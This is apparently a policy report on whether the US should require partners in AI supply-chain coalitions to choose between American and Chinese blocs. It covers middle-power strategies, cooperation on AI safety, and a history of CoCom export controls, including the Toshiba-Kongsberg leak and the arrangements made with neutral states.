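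The objection makes a good case that WAICO is not neutral, but a weaker case that its members are captive. The second case would be stronger if Beijing attached conditions to its training and technology, or adopted the limits on foreign downloads of its models that officials have reportedly discussed, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). WAICO may also have little influence. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies were not particularly successful, though she finds this offer more attractive than most.

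### How dependence becomes subordination

Middle powers would have the same reason to object if China were the one demanding exclusivity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) describes how a country can keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control. Hospitals, factories and government offices adopt a foreign platform. Their data builds up inside it, and their staff learn skills that are useful nowhere else. After some years, the government is reluctant to disrupt services that citizens rely on. If the supplier or its government then changes the terms, the country has to accept them.

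The American order against Anthropic's newest models in June shows how quickly a country can lose access to a supplier's AI. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls. An exclusivity rule would make such a cut-off more dangerous if the rule led a country to give up its other suppliers.

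*The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, questioned whether countries really had to choose between American and Chinese technology. States have hedged between great powers for decades, and AI use was still so limited that many governments saw no reason to hurry. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper from the same institute, sets out four strategies. An exclusivity rule would affect each of them differently.

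A state can specialise, making itself hard to replace in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has done through ASML and Taiwan through TSMC. The Chatham House researchers advise governments to choose one or two niches, block foreign takeovers of important companies, and trade what they make for guaranteed access to models or computing. They consider Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom. Specialising is compatible with membership of either bloc, but it also attracts pressure. ASML has almost no competition in its field, yet it had to give up some of its sales to China.

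A state that aligns commits itself to one superpower's technology in return for access, security and lower costs. The paper's example is the UAE, which used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project. Washington is asking for something close to this, but the researchers attach conditions. They want the terms set out in a bilateral agreement where possible, with guarantees of access and a statement of when either side may suspend the deal. They also want the junior partner to keep a way out. The Pax Silica Declaration contains none of these terms. A state that left WAICO because of the declaration alone would accept the drawbacks of alignment without getting the guarantees.

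Several states pool money, computing, research and bargaining power. The European Union has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers, research programmes and a common AI law, although its members still depend heavily on American cloud companies. Smaller groups, such as the Nordic or Gulf states, may find it easier to agree. The main benefit of pooling is that a superpower finds it harder to isolate one member of a group.

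In the paper, "hedging" covers more than keeping ties with both rivals. A hedging state combines technology from several foreign suppliers and builds its own where independence matters most. Japan, for example, uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services while investing in Japanese-language models for its government. An exclusivity rule would not affect that mix, which has no Chinese component, but it would affect states that want to keep China as a second source. Hedging is also technically demanding, because governments need experts who can make different systems work together, procurement rules that prevent lock-in, and replacement suppliers arranged in advance. Even then, the American, Chinese and European sides may all become suspicious of hedging states.

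All four are meant to preserve a state's ability to say no. None brings full sovereignty, as the Chatham House researchers conclude, and a state could combine several of them.

Pressure could also backfire on Washington. Ryan Hass, a former China director on the US National Security Council, argued in Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition*, published in Singapore in 2025, that heavy-handed American pressure could push Southeast Asian countries towards Chinese AI. He was writing before either coalition existed, so his prediction is about pressure in general. Hass thought it would be dangerous for the region to look exclusively aligned with one power against the other. He advised its countries not to choose technology on ideological grounds, and to warn both powers that capricious policy would discourage long-term investment in their systems.

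### Modular sovereignty and the reach of the draft letter

The Brookings paper develops the sharing strategy into what it calls modular sovereignty, in which a group of middle powers keeps some independent capacity at the most important layers of the AI stack and accepts dependence at the others. Members would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing, testing and carefully governed datasets. Each country would keep control of its own applications and how it uses them. The group would work inside Pax Silica on supply chains and protection against Chinese pressure, and outside it on models, data and the ability to move between cloud providers.

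The proposal starts with robots and industrial systems, where American platforms are less entrenched. China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the group would avoid competing on price. It would focus on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care which country's law applies to the operator. The first joint venture could be Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robotics with investment from 44 companies and organisations.

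Much of the money would come from public purchasing. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If governments committed a fixed share of that spending in chosen categories, suppliers could borrow against the contracts, much as Airbus did with its launch orders. Members could still work with American or Chinese companies, but could not divert shared assets to them.

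The draft letter might forbid parallel projects that have nothing to do with Beijing. The Brookings paper reads the phrase "duplicative initiatives" as broad enough to cover them, which could include a shared European, Japanese and Korean model. It argues that this should worry those governments more than the choice between Washington and Beijing.

The anonymous official who spoke to Reuters gave a narrower purpose, to stop countries from belonging to both the American and the Chinese camps. But recipients would have to follow the text of the letter, and an official's explanation to a journalist would not bind the department. Helberg's remarks in June are another reason to take the broad reading seriously, because he criticised national AI stacks as duplication without referring to China's partners in particular. Officials could settle the matter by adding a sentence that limits the rule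 to Chinese-led organisations before they send the letter, if they ever send it.

### Whether such a coalition could be large enough

The obvious counterargument is that the available funding is far too small. Five American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. In its tender for AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres), the EU offers up to €10 billion in public money and hopes to attract €20 billion from investors. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that the most likely European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

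Noetra's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the flagship of an independent coalition would run on hardware under American jurisdiction. Washington could respond to the coalition by tightening licences for those chips. The timetable is also slow. The first European gigafactories should open around mid-2028, and Noetra expects its main robotics model around fiscal year 2030. A similar earlier project, Gaia-X, was supposed to create a federated European cloud, but years of standards work and pilot projects produced no competitor to the American companies.

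The reply is that the coalition needs only enough capacity to stop one supplier or government from shutting down its most important services, not enough to match American spending. Stockpiles of chips, smaller specialised models and open-weight models as a fallback would help. American companies also depend on European lithography machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials. Brookings advises against using this mutual dependence as a threat, but thinks it gives both sides a reason for restraint.

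The scale objection is very strong against any plan to build a rival to the best American models, but weaker against shared purchasing rules and portable software, which cost much less. A hospital that can move its records and programs to another provider has some protection even if its country never trains a large model. But that protection depends on how good the alternatives are, and for many buyers the cheapest alternative is a Chinese open-weight model.

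### Keeping safety apart from the contest

The third case applies even if blocs continue to compete commercially. An attack on a power grid using an AI model does the same harm whether a friendly country or a rival supplied the model. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh compare global regulation to a barrel, which holds water only up to its shortest stave, because a gap in one country's rules can endanger every country. A bloc that excludes a state from safety work because of its other memberships may therefore make itself less safe.

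Their figures give this argument mixed support. Documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but that count does not show how many crossed a border, and more reporting may explain part of the rise. They also cite an EU agency's tally of 11,079 cyberattacks and similar incidents in a year, of which 322 (about 3%) affected several member states. Many of the attacks may have had nothing to do with AI. The argument therefore depends more on how bad a rare cross-border disaster could be than on how often incidents have spread so far.

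People on both sides of the rivalry hold this position. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists to discuss extreme risks. They also call for international safety standards. In 2025 more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a Call for AI Red Lines, which urged the UN to set binding limits on AI development. In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group mentions the call and suggests that Washington and Beijing may be starting to want the same things on safety, unlike on most other subjects. She sees an opportunity in the two countries' official AI dialogue, which was still taking shape in July.

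Lu's evidence is a change in what Chinese leaders say. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the dangers of the most capable models as distant. In Shanghai, Xi called for early-warning and emergency systems and for measures against "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in the same collection, says this is his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. She is not sure that he means what international safety researchers mean by it, a system escaping its developers' control. Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and for a preference for domestic technology. Lu also leaves open whether China will act on these statements.

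Supporters of separate safety work need not oppose export controls. Belfield, for example, wants both an allied lead in AI and an international agency that includes rivals. For contact between rivals, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest that experts discuss routine risks, specialist international bodies take up risks in particular sectors, and senior officials meet only about the gravest risks. These discussions would take place within the UN, where the states in both coalitions already have seats, so no state would have to leave its coalition to take part. However, the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and would see a UN venue as a form of it.

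China's government also mixes the two subjects. In the safety passage of his speech, Xi went straight from human control of AI to opposing "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. A safety meeting that opened on those terms could easily turn into an argument about chips. Some safety work is also hard to separate from the race, since a test for dangerous abilities can reveal how capable a model is.

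Two of the cases against exclusivity are in tension. Beijing argues that blockades destroy the trust that shared rules need, but safety can be kept apart from the blockades only if they do less harm to shared rules than Beijing claims. There is modest evidence that it can be kept apart. In November 2024, with American chip controls in force, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a statement of principle, a much smaller commitment for two rivals than exchanging test results or reporting their own accidents.

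### Where the positions part

The disagreement between these positions and the case for making partners choose comes down to four questions.

1. **Does exclusivity contain technology?** Washington's case needs controlled goods to leak less through exclusive members than through states with ties to both sides. If they leak at the same rate, export controls are doing the work and the membership rule adds only costs.

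2. **Do states comply?** A government might leave WAICO, refuse to choose, or give up its seat while its companies go on using Chinese models. Hass expects that too much pressure would drive some countries towards China. If he is right, the rule could shrink the American bloc.

3. **Does exclusivity crowd out safety cooperation?** Beijing says that blocs destroy the necessary trust, while Belfield thinks an allied lead could bring a rival to negotiate. The most useful evidence would be a safety channel that closed, or never opened, because a state came under pressure to choose.

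4. **Can safety be kept separate?** If it can, the United States could run an exclusive supply-chain coalition and still exchange warnings with China, and the safety objection to exclusivity would lose most of its force. If it cannot, any gain in containing technology has to be weighed against the warnings that states stop sharing.

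## How CoCom worked and what leaked

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the longest test of whether a group of allies can keep technology from a rival superpower. For 44 years its members withheld militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and other communist states. Nearly all of them were military allies of the United States, so any technology that leaked through them leaked through countries that had already chosen a side.

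CoCom members had not promised to give up their other ties to the Soviet bloc. They kept embassies in Moscow and sold the bloc anything that was not on a control list. On the scale of pressure introduced earlier, this was narrow conditional access. Washington tried to go further only occasionally, mostly with poor results.

### A gentlemen's agreement

In 1948 the US government began recruiting its Western European allies for a joint embargo. The talks were secret, partly because several governments doubted that the embargo was legal, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). CoCom opened in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953.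 Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to 17.

CoCom had no treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that its members had ever put an agreement in writing. They undertook to follow licensing rules they had all agreed on. This informality suited governments that did not want to defend the embargo at home. In Italy, where the Communist Party won almost a third of the vote, officials hardly admitted that their country was a member. West German officials thought CoCom would collapse if parliaments had to ratify it, because the French would refuse to acknowledge it in public.

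A ministerial group was supposed to set policy but soon stopped meeting, which left the work to mid-level diplomats and technical specialists. The secretariat supporting them had only about a dozen staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000, and for years it copied its reports on a hand-cranked duplicating machine (Wrubel, 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*).

During the Korean War the members set up a second committee, ChinCom, with stricter rules for China and North Korea. They dropped the stricter rules in 1957, and the same controls applied to China and the Soviet Union until the United States began to favour China after 1979.

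### From the list to the licence

CoCom kept three lists. The munitions list covered weapons and the atomic energy list covered reactors and nuclear materials, and members seldom argued about either. Most of the disputes concerned the industrial list of dual-use goods, such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. It had three grades:

- **List I:** goods that members would not sell to a communist country without special permission.
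- **List II:** goods they could sell up to a fixed quantity.
- **List III:** goods they could sell freely, provided they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale to the committee.

A French company that wanted to sell a List I computer to a Soviet ministry had to apply to the French government for an export licence. The French delegate took the case to the weekly meeting in Paris as an exception request. The other governments had 18 days, plus any extensions, to consider it. American officials asked what the machine could do, who would use it and whether the buyer could get one outside CoCom. Any government could block the sale by objecting. If none did, the French government issued the licence.

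A government could still override the committee by citing its national interest, but a State Department official counted only about a dozen such cases in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward sales off the agenda or settled them privately at a high level.

Exceptions became routine during détente, the easing of East-West tension in the late 1960s and 1970s. Their value rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The committee rejected 31 of the 1,087 requests before it in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those. The allies considered the American objections hypocritical because American exporters accounted for about half of all requests, largely as a result of their world lead in computers.

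Each member government relied entirely on its own customs officers, police and courts to enforce CoCom's controls, and the committee could not punish a member that did nothing. To help governments track shipments, the importing country certified in writing that the goods would arrive and that the buyer would not resell them without permission, then confirmed delivery. The system depended on honest paperwork and on governments that wanted to check it.

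Wrubel describes a 1976 case that shows how easily a member could avoid the rules. An American company, Cyril Bath, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The U.S. government first refused, then agreed because a French company was already selling similar presses there. But CoCom turned down the exception because the French government had never asked the committee for approval and would not admit to the sales. Cyril Bath lost the order, and the Soviet Union could still get presses from France.

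The United States was the only member with re-export controls. A French company that had bought an American machine under licence needed a new licence from the US Commerce Department before it could sell the machine on. French companies complained that American officials could use these licences to delay them while their American competitors won the contract. Other allies thought the practice infringed their sovereignty.

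### What American aid bought

In its early years CoCom depended on American aid to Western Europe. The region was still recovering from the war, and the United States was paying for much of the recovery through the Marshall Plan. In 1949 American aid to the region was worth almost $6.3 billion, more than three times its total trade of about $1.8 billion with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 explicitly threatened to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc.

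Washington never carried out the threat. The act let the president continue aid if ending it would harm American security, and a CoCom exception gave him grounds to do so. This gave the allies some room to trade and let the United States avoid a public quarrel. It is impossible to tell how much the threat deterred the allies, because the lack of punishments could mean either that they complied or that Washington ignored violations.

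By 1955 aid had fallen to $2 billion and trade with Eastern Europe had grown to almost $2.5 billion. The Office of Technology Assessment cites estimates that the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, at the height of the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. It then settled at around 150. The end of the war explains part of the fall, but European governments were also pressing for a shorter list.

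By the 1980s, recovery had also enabled European and Japanese companies to make some of the best equipment in the world, often without American parts, so US law did not reach it. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, writes that the allies increasingly suspected Washington of defining controlled products to cover European and Japanese exports but not American ones.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

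When Washington could no longer use aid to influence its allies, it tried political pressure and then US law. In November 1962 it tried to stop them from selling large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would veto an embargo in CoCom. The West German government made its companies cancel signed contracts, but Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan also kept selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and prompted the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

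The larger dispute came 20 years later. Western European governments were helping to build a pipeline to bring them Siberian gas, and the American government thought this would make them dependent on the Soviet Union. When the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan responded by restricting American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. He later extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American parts or technology. European manufacturers that had already signed contracts now faced American penalties for sales that were legal in their own countries.

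Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister spoke of economic warfare against Western Europe. Britain and France used laws that barred companies on their territory from obeying the American order, and European governments told their firms to deliver. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) concludes that the embargo barely affected the Soviet Union.

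*The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) reports that the dispute left the leading CoCom allies deeply suspicious of American motives for years. Many of them no longer distinguished between what Washington wanted for its own foreign policy and what the committee had agreed for military reasons. After the dispute, no other member would adopt re-export controls or intrusive checks on how foreign buyers used dual-use goods, which might have caught more of the leakage.

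Still, CoCom survived, and in some ways it became stricter. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, its members had agreed to stop proposing exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union. In January 1982, during the pipeline quarrel, they held their first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years, according to the National Academies, and two more high-level meetings followed by 1985. The allies were willing to restrict technology when they shared the military worry behind the request, but they refused when the purpose was to punish Moscow over Poland at the expense of European manufacturers.

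### The Soviet acquisition programme

The most detailed evidence on leakage comes from Soviet documents. Around 1980 a Soviet double agent, code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence lists of the Western technology Moscow wanted, with the budget for each item. American officials used these lists in two public reports, the second being the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

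It describes two Soviet programmes for acquiring Western technology. In the first, weapons designers sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, made up of the heads of the main defence ministries. The commission set priorities and budgets, then assigned the requests to collectors, chiefly the KGB, the military intelligence service GRU, and the Eastern European services that worked for them. The collectors looked for documents and single machines that Soviet engineers could study and copy. In the second programme, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought production equipment in bulk through intermediaries. Soviet factories received more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics between the early 1970s and the early 1980s.

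The first programme alone brought in 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year, many of them unclassified. More than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited in the early 1980s. Soviet designers estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of development. Soviet engineers also copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor and kept most of its part number to avoid confusion.

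American officials published these figures while they were campaigning for tighter controls, and the estimates of savings came from Soviet managers who had reason to exaggerate. But the collectors met only about a third of the more than 3,500 requests the ministries made each year in the early 1980s, which does not help the case for alarm. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took this as a strong sign that export controls, counterintelligence and company security were having some effect, though it did not try to separate the effects of the three.

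About 60% of the most significant acquisitions were American in origin, and much of the collecting was espionage aimed at defence contractors. According to Lind and Mastanduno, some 60 Soviet agents worked from the consulate near Silicon Valley, and about 100 from the embassy in Tokyo. Stricter controls by allies would not have prevented the theft of documents in California. However, around three quarters of the most significant items were probably under some form of Western government control, so officials had mostly identified the right technology but failed to protect it.

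### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the propellers

The best-known leak involved companies in two member countries. The Soviet navy had learned, apparently from an American spy ring led by John Walker, that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by the noise of their propellers. Smoother blades would be quieter, but cutting them required computer-controlled milling machines, which shape metal with a rotating tool. These machines can cut more complex curves when they can move in more directions, or axes, at once. CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more independent axes.

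In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links, Tekmashimport, approached a small Japanese trading company, which took the request to Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine agreed in April 1981 to supply four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, provided the computer controllers and software. A second deal, in April 1983, added four five-axis machines for $10.7 million.

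Both companies lied on their licence applications. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the nine-axis machines were a simpler two-axis model for a civilian plant, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers were for the same simpler equipment. Neither government checked the machines closely enough to notice. According to the Christian Science Monitor, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg downgraded the machines for export, and Kongsberg's staff restored them in Leningrad. Two of the machines were in place by December 1983.

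There are two accounts of how the sale came to light, and both may be true. In one, an employee of the small trading company tried to blackmail his colleagues and then reported them to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale. The public did not find out until 1987, about six years after the first contract.

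The Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more, and barred the export broker, C. Itoh, for three months. Senior executives of Toshiba Machine and its parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for later supplying parts and software, because the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed (*Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, Los Angeles Times). Bown puts the fine at $15,000.

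Congress wanted tougher penalties. According to Marks in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, a US law of August 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years and excluded both companies and the Toshiba Corporation from US government contracts. But Congress softened the sanctions because the US military needed some of the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missile. The law also allowed sanctions on foreign companies for future violations of CoCom rules. Bown thinks this could have backfired, because allies would be less willing to add a product to the list if their own companies faced heavy American penalties for selling it. After the propeller case, an unsigned policy paper in the CIA's declassified files similarly argued that mandatory sanctions would reduce foreign cooperation.

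The military damage is much less certain than the sale. King's College London found estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. Bown cites $8 billion for new tracking equipment. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that a congressman told Japan's trade minister the navy would need 30 more submarines at $1 billion each. These estimates are too far apart to be much use. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had the technology from French equipment, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba*. The claim served Toshiba's interests, but the dates give it some support, since the machines cannot explain any submarine that was quiet before the end of 1983.

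Weak enforcement in one member country also gave companies in others a commercial reason to break the rules. Lind and Mastanduno write that Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. Investigations after the scandal found that Kongsberg had worked since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain on sales to the Soviet Union.

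### Three lessons from CoCom

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, who teach government at Dartmouth College, draw three lessons from this history to argue that American controls on China will disappoint their supporters.

Their first lesson is that export controls grow. The Biden administration promised a "high fence" around a "small yard" of critical technologies, and CoCom's members also meant to leave ordinary trade alone. But a modern army draws on the whole civilian economy, so almost any advanced product can look strategic. In 1976 a Pentagon task force recommended controlling design and manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, which made it even harder to separate military from civilian technology. Presidents used export licences to punish or reward Moscow. Members of Congress attacked any sale that might have helped the Soviet army, so officials kept controls on personal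 computers that anybody could buy in a shop. The researchers argue that as controls grow, there is more to enforce and allied companies have more to lose by complying.

Their evidence is good for the American list but weaker for CoCom's, which in 1976 had little more than half as many items as in 1952. The length of a list is a crude measure, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole industry. Even so, the allies' veto seems to have held the joint list down, except when the Korean War or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan alarmed the members. Washington faces no such veto when it writes controls alone. It widened its chip rules for China in October 2023 and again in December 2024, and a former Biden official told the researchers that he had fought every day to keep the controls narrow.

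The second lesson is that the Soviet Union got much of the technology it wanted and still fell behind, because its economy could not make good use of it. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and adopting a new process could make them fall short. Some were so afraid of improvising that they made British suppliers of chemical equipment rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry report evidence of similar waste from Soviet archives. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all try to buy the same IBM computer, bidding up its price. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology, and Lind and Mastanduno think scarcity may even be pushing them to innovate.

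Their third lesson concerns alliances. CoCom's members feared the same enemy, had little trade to lose and met constantly in committee, yet they still went through the pipeline crisis and the Toshiba affair. The United States now asks for similar restraint from countries that fear China less and trade with it far more. The researchers therefore advise against a new formal CoCom, which would force governments "to make, or appear to make, a choice between the two sides". They expect that some, perhaps South Korea, would decline to join and that the United States would then feel obliged to punish them.

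### What counts as success

Other writers conclude from the same record that CoCom worked. Marks says export controls played a critical part in winning the Cold War, and points out that Russia after 1989 looked to visitors more like America in the early 1950s than like the modern West. But central planning could have left Russia that far behind without any embargo. Galeev and Sastry also say that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", though later in the same article they call its results mixed.

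Much of the disagreement is about CoCom's goal. If the goal was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, CoCom failed, as Lind and Mastanduno say, because Soviet forces threatened NATO for four decades. A fairer test is whether it delayed Soviet military progress, because NATO decided in 1952 to offset the larger Soviet armies with better weapons. That required NATO to stay some years ahead, which it did. Philip Hanson, in a standard study of Soviet technology imports, judged that the embargo "probably" mattered by slowing Soviet military progress.

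Nobody has a reliable figure for the delay. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and had shrunk to four to six years a decade later because of Soviet acquisitions. These estimates are hard to reconcile, although both came from the same department. They also measure the whole gap between the two countries, and controls could account for anywhere from almost none of it to several years.

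Controls also raised Soviet costs, since stealing technology took money. Moscow set aside about half a billion rubles a year for its first acquisition programme, or about 2.5 billion over five years. By its own accounts, it saved about 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. It probably did not spend the whole fund, and the savings leave out the value of getting a weapon sooner, so the programme may well have been worth the money. The embargo cost the West money too. Wallerstein and Snyder report that a consultant to the National Academies estimated that export controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985.

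A two-year delay would satisfy people who want a lead in AI so that developers have time for safety work, provided the developers used the time for that. CoCom's record modestly supports their case. It gives much less support to anyone who expects controls to keep a rival out of the race. It also does not show that allies leak less after promising to have nothing to do with the other side, because CoCom never required that promise.

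### Where the comparison breaks down

The Soviet Union largely stayed out of the Western economy. Stalin turned down the Marshall Plan, and trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10% of CoCom members' total trade. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and its trade with the United States reached $690.6 billion in 2022, according to Marks. A government that joins an embargo on China therefore risks much more than CoCom members did, and Beijing can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. One condition still favours an embargo as much as it did in 1950: the United States and its close partners again control most of the advanced equipment.

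CoCom's controls also worked best on things that were hard to hide. A 220-tonne milling machine has to pass through a port, where an inspector can count its axes. A chip is small enough to smuggle, but customs officers can still seize it. An AI model's trained parameters, or weights, are a computer file, so a thief can copy them without removing the original, and no border official will see them leave. If the developer releases the weights openly, anyone can download them without stealing them.

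Copied weights are also easier to use than a stolen blueprint. Soviet engineers needed years to turn Western documents into a working product, and often failed. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union's weakness at absorbing technology hurt it more than CoCom did. Such weakness gives less protection when a model is copied, because anyone with the copy and enough chips can run it almost at once. But the new owner does not learn from the copy how to train the next model, and needs a lot of hardware to run it for millions of users. CoCom's history is therefore a better guide to controls on chips and chipmaking machines than to controls on models.

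The last difference is institutional. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at the same time, whereas the United States now negotiates chip controls with one government after another. Chinese companies have used the gaps to stockpile equipment before the next country's rules took effect. Pax Silica's planned working group on technology security could become a standing committee like CoCom. But under the State Department's draft letter, Washington would judge which other memberships conflict with Pax Silica, while every CoCom member, even Luxembourg, had a veto over the committee's decisions.

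## How neutral and non-aligned states dealt with CoCom

Austria, Finland, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of CoCom. All five were Western European democracies that called themselves neutral, and US officials worried that the Soviet bloc could buy from them whatever CoCom's members refused to sell. According to *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019), the five supplied roughly half of the goods that non-communist countries sold to communist Europe during the Korean War, and almost 40% at the end of the 1950s. These shares were so high partly because total East-West trade had shrunk.

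Neutral suppliers could undermine the embargo in two ways. A trader in Zurich or Stockholm could buy a controlled machine in a CoCom country and send it on to a communist buyer, a route that Czechoslovak officials tried hard to use in the early 1950s. Swedish and Swiss factories could also make many of the controlled goods. This weakened discipline inside CoCom, because European members did not want to restrict goods that communist buyers could order from a neutral competitor. Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary behind many of the Reagan administration's technology controls, was still making this argument to Finnish officials in 1986.

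The neutral states needed American technology but did not want to join a Western bloc to get it. A Swedish emergency-planning board warned that an American embargo would push the country back into the "horse and carriage" era. According to *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019), the Americans warned the Austrians in 1984 that without tighter controls they would have only "pastries and 1950s machinery" left.

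### Conduct and membership

Washington could make demands about a neutral state's conduct, such as guarding a particular machine or not reselling it to Moscow, or about its membership of organisations. Customs officers can carry out the first kind of demand without publicity, but joining or leaving an organisation is a public act, and other governments will see it as taking sides.

American re-export controls on AI chips are demands about a state's conduct, while the State Department's draft letter of August 2026 made a demand about membership. The department's October statement falls between the two because it concerns a state's conduct, but only inside the rival's organisation.

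### The agreements of 1951

Sweden and Switzerland were free to join CoCom at the start, but both refused, saying membership would be incompatible with neutrality. CoCom's members then sought "parallel" controls from them.

In October 1950 the Swedish government agreed to stop re-exports of strategic Western goods to the Soviet Union. Washington also wanted limits on exports of Swedish-made goods, so it delayed and reduced sales of strategic materials to Sweden. In June 1951 the American ambassador reached an unofficial agreement with Dag Hammarskjöld, a Swedish state secretary who later led the United Nations. Sweden would not re-export American strategic goods, and would avoid selling its own to communist countries where possible. Swedish companies needed their government's approval to sell listed goods to the East. If the government refused, the companies had instructions to tell the customer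 that they lacked capacity or raw materials.

The Swiss government first offered to hold its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at their 1949–50 level, so that Swiss firms would not profit from the embargo. This satisfied Britain and France, but the US government wanted tighter limits and blocked many Swiss purchases until it got them. In the oral Hotz-Linder agreement of July 1951, the Swiss agreed to cut many of these exports to an "essential" level. *Österreich und das COCOM* (Stankövsky, 1990) notes that the idea of "normal business" came from the Second World War, when Switzerland had applied it to all the warring states. The Swiss could therefore see the limit as part of their own tradition of neutrality. They ended the agreement in 1954 but kept some restrictions.

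Secrecy was essential to both bargains. In 1949 the Swiss had warned that if their talks with the Americans became known, they would have to deny flatly that they meant to cooperate. Washington could accept this because, as the Swedish historian Birgit Karlsson put it, for the Americans "the contents of policy were more important than the form", while for Sweden the form mattered more.

Both governments kept their official neutrality and their supply of American goods. But as an outsider, Sweden had no vote in CoCom and had to keep proving that it was reliable. Polish buyers who could not get ball bearings from Sweden got them from NATO countries. Denmark, a full member of CoCom, had a more independent trade policy than Sweden, because small members could combine to block American proposals, while the neutrals each negotiated with Washington separately.

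Communist Yugoslavia got access on different grounds. After it broke with the Soviet bloc in 1948, CoCom's members treated it much like Austria and Finland, allowing sales but watching for diversion. Jensen-Eriksen writes that in 1951 the United States, Britain and France dropped most of their restrictions to support Yugoslavia against Soviet military pressure. CoCom also stopped requiring its members to report their strategic exports to Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia did not have to join anything, but its case is weak evidence about what conduct CoCom demanded in return for access, since its value as an obstacle to Moscow seems to have been enough to secure it.

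### Datasaab and renewed pressure

Neutral states had few difficulties with American controls during détente. This changed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and especially under Reagan, whose officials had read the 1976 Pentagon task force report closely. The report recommended that the United States sell neutral countries only the technology it would also sell to the Soviet Union. In October 1981 the US Customs Service began Operation Exodus, a campaign against technology smuggling that had 300 full-time agents by 1983.

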